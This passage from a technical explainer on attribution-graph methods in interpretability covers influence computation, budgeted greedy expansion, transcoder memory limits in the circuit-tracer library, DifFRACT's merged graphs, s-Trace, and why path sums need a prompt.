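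Back substitution gives the same result in a single sweep from the output to the inputs, without storing the matrix. The program processes the targets layer by layer, starting at the output. Each feature's influence is final by the time the program reaches it, because all the nodes it feeds are in later layers. The program runs the backward pass for that feature, multiplies the normalized edges by the feature's influence, adds the products to a running list of influences, and discards the edges. For 100,000 nodes, the list takes up 0.4 MB. The program can also skip the backward pass for any feature whose influence is below a cutoff. Random walks that reach a skipped feature end there, so no score can be too low by more than the total influence of the skipped features.

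Hanna and colleagues state that their library prunes with the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, but do not specify in their paper whether the program inverts the matrix or multiplies vectors. At the library's default limit of 7,500 features, the choice makes little difference to the running time because computing the edges takes much longer than either method.

### Expanding the most influential features first

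Backward passes take most of the time, so the best way to save time is to run fewer of them. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph adaptively. They first compute the edges into the logits. Then they estimate which features have the most influence, compute the edges into those features, and update the estimates. They repeat the last three steps until they have computed the incoming edges of a set number of features. Throughout, they treat features whose incoming edges they have not yet computed as error nodes.

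With a budget of three passes, the small graph develops like this:

1. The pass from y finds f1 and f3, with an influence of 0.5 each.
2. The pass from f3 finds f2 with 0.17 and raises f1 to 0.83.
3. The pass from f1 finds e1 with 0.83.

Feature f2 remains unexpanded, so e2 is missing from the graph. The program can determine how much is missing from the share of random walks that end at f2, which is 17%.

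This check works in general. Every pass returns all the edges into its target, so the target's shares are final, and later passes can only raise the scores of other nodes. A walk that stops at an unexpanded feature could have gone on to visit any earlier node, so a node's true influence is at most its current score plus the probability that a walk stops at such a feature. In the example, e2 has a score of 0 and a true influence of 0.17, which equals this limit.

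The limit does not show where the missing influence belongs, and a greedy search can miss the most important feature in a graph. Suppose 600 features each supply 0.1% of the input to y, and all of them get their entire input from one feature, g. Another feature, p, supplies the other 40% and gets its own input in equal parts from 300 features, which read directly from the tokens. The true influence of g is 60%, more than that of p. But each of the 300 features behind p has an influence of 0.13%, slightly more than each of the 600. With a budget of 300 passes, the search expands y, p and 298 of the features behind p. It never expands any of the 600, so g does not appear in the graph.

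With a larger budget, g would appear with a score of 0.1% after the first pass from one of the 600. Its score would rise by the same amount with each further pass, so it would soon reach the top of the queue. The search therefore finds such a feature late, and with a small budget the search will probably end before then. This pattern is plausible, since Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in one graph. Working through the layers in order with a cutoff would have the same problem if the cutoff were above 0.1%.

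### Fitting the graph on one GPU

The circuit-tracer library, by Hanna and colleagues, limits the work by capping the number of features it expands. By default, it expands up to 7,500 features and runs 256 backward passes at a time, which makes about 30 batches. Batching makes the passes run much faster on a GPU, although it doesn't reduce the number of operations. It also needs more memory, because the gradients of the whole batch have to fit on the GPU.

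The transcoders take more memory than the graph. One cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features, which write to 13.5 layers on average. The model's vectors have 2,304 entries, so the decoders contain about 78 billion numbers. In 16-bit precision they take up around 156 GB, compared with 5 GB for the model. A prompt with 10,000 active features needs only about 0.6 GB of the decoders.

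By default, the library therefore leaves the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed, so memory use is close to that of the model alone. Users can also move other parts to disk or main memory during the calculation. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. They tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. A package from a fork of their project also lists transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

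Prompt length remains a constraint. When Neuronpedia added graphs for the four-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, it limited prompts to 64 tokens until its developers could add memory optimizations.

### A budgeted search in an image model

*DifFRACT* studies an image model with 1,024 positions for image patches and 512 for text tokens, more than most language prompts have. A feature can be active at any of these positions. Although each graph explains only one feature at one position and one denoising step, running a backward pass for every earlier feature would have been infeasible.

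The search is similar to Ameisen and colleagues'. It ranks each unexpanded feature by its edges into the features already expanded, weighted by how strongly those expanded features influence the target. It stops after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on an H100, or 2.4 seconds each. The researchers built about 150 graphs for their case studies, which would take about 100 hours if every graph used all 1,000 passes.

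The search also skips every edge below a fixed size, so a source that acts through thousands of small edges can stay out of the graph however large the budget is. When the budget runs out, the program collects the edges from unexpanded features in separate error nodes. The inputs of each node then still add up, apart from totals below the same threshold, and an analyst can see how much the search left unexplained.

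The resulting graphs typically have about 10,000 nodes, so the researchers merge all the positions at which the same feature is active into one node. This makes the graph about ten times smaller, but it can change the path sums. For example, according to the paper, contributions from different positions can cancel. If a feature adds 3 to the target from one image patch and subtracts 3 from another, its merged edge is zero.

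Merging can also create paths that the network lacks, as grouping features from different layers does. Suppose a feature s feeds m only at patch 1, and m feeds the target only from patch 2. No path leads from s to the target, but the merged graph contains s→m→target. *DifFRACT* prunes after merging, so such paths can count towards the influence scores.

The merged graphs have about 900 to 1,000 nodes and between 270,000 and 410,000 edges. Pruning to the nodes that account for 80% of the influence and the edges that account for 98% reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and edges by a factor of 10. Pruning also widens the gap between a node's preactivation and the sum of its inputs by about 4 percentage points on average. Ameisen and colleagues report much larger reductions from pruning, but their graphs still contain a separate node for each position, and *DifFRACT* never removes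 error nodes.

### Searches that avoid the full sum

The greedy search of Dunefsky and colleagues takes little compute because it follows only the strongest paths. If it keeps N paths per step in a model with L layers, it examines at most about N × L features, regardless of how many are active.

The search ranks single paths, while the adaptive method of Ameisen and colleagues ranks nodes by the sum over all the paths found so far. The rankings can differ when a source acts along many paths. A source with 50 paths of weight 0.01 has a total influence of 0.5, but each of its paths ranks below a single path of weight 0.02 from another source. Ameisen and colleagues describe their pruning as more global than that of Dunefsky and colleagues.

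*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph whose nodes are the vectors at each token position, before and after each MLP, instead of features. Its edges are single attention-head moves, MLP updates and residual connections. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads, run on 100 tokens, gives 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges, of which all but about 9,300 belong to attention heads. Each edge carries a vector, and its score is the size of that vector divided by the total size of all vectors entering the same node. The method computes these scores from one forward pass, without transcoders or backward passes.

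The s-Trace method starts at the last token in the last layer and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into the nodes it has already reached, until it has added s edges. This greedy search gives only an approximation, because finding the best subgraph of a given size would be intractable in models of this scale. An edge's score depends only on its share of one node's input, not on how much that node matters to the output. So an edge that supplies most of a minor node's input can score higher than one that supplies a modest share of an important node's input.

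Kervadec and colleagues check the selection by running the model with all the other edges removed and comparing its predicted probabilities with the original model's. They did this for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on several thousand short texts. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the subgraph recovered 40–60% of the probability mass, and further improvement required many more edges. In the graph with five million edges, these fractions are about 5,000 and 50,000 edges.

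This supports the assumption in pruning that a small part of the computation determines the most likely token. It also suggests that the threshold should depend on whether the goal is to explain that token or the whole distribution. However, an MLP update is a single edge here, so the numbers don't measure how many of its features are needed. The scores are also unsigned, and s-Trace doesn't calculate how much one node influences another.

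### Why the sum needs a prompt

In principle, one could compute path sums between all the features in a dictionary once and look them up for any prompt. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues has 10 million features. The matrix for all pairs would take up 400 terabytes, and a general inverse would need 2 × 10^21 operations, or about two years on one H100. On a given prompt, about a hundred of those features are active at each position, which reduces the number of pairs there by a factor of 10 billion.

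Faster hardware would not be enough to sum influence over the whole dictionary, because much of the sum depends on the prompt. The edges between token positions contain attention weights, which the model computes from the prompt, so only the direct connections within a single position are the same for every prompt. A path also carries influence only if all the features along it are active, but a sum over the whole dictionary treats all 10 million features as active at once, which never happens.

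Paths through inactive features can obscure the paths through active ones. Suppose a source reaches a target through one active feature, with a weight of 1 on both edges, and through a million other features, with a weight of 0.03 or −0.03 on each edge, at random. Each of the million paths has a weight of only ±0.0009, but their sum is typically about 0.9 in magnitude, almost as large as the weight of the first path. If a prompt activates only a hundred of the million features and the sum includes only those, it is typically about 0.009.

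Ameisen and colleagues looked for spurious connections in their 18-layer model. For 1,000 features from their graphs for addition problems, they compared the virtual weight between each pair with how often the pair was active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Most of the smallest weights connected features that were never active together, as did a significant proportion of the very largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. They treat this as suggestive, because the sample may have missed the rare tokens on which a connection matters. A strong negative weight may itself be why two features are never active together.

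Some calculations without a prompt take little compute if they cover only direct effects on one feature at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary to calculate how much each token would directly add to the feature's preactivation. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to European surnames, most of them Polish.
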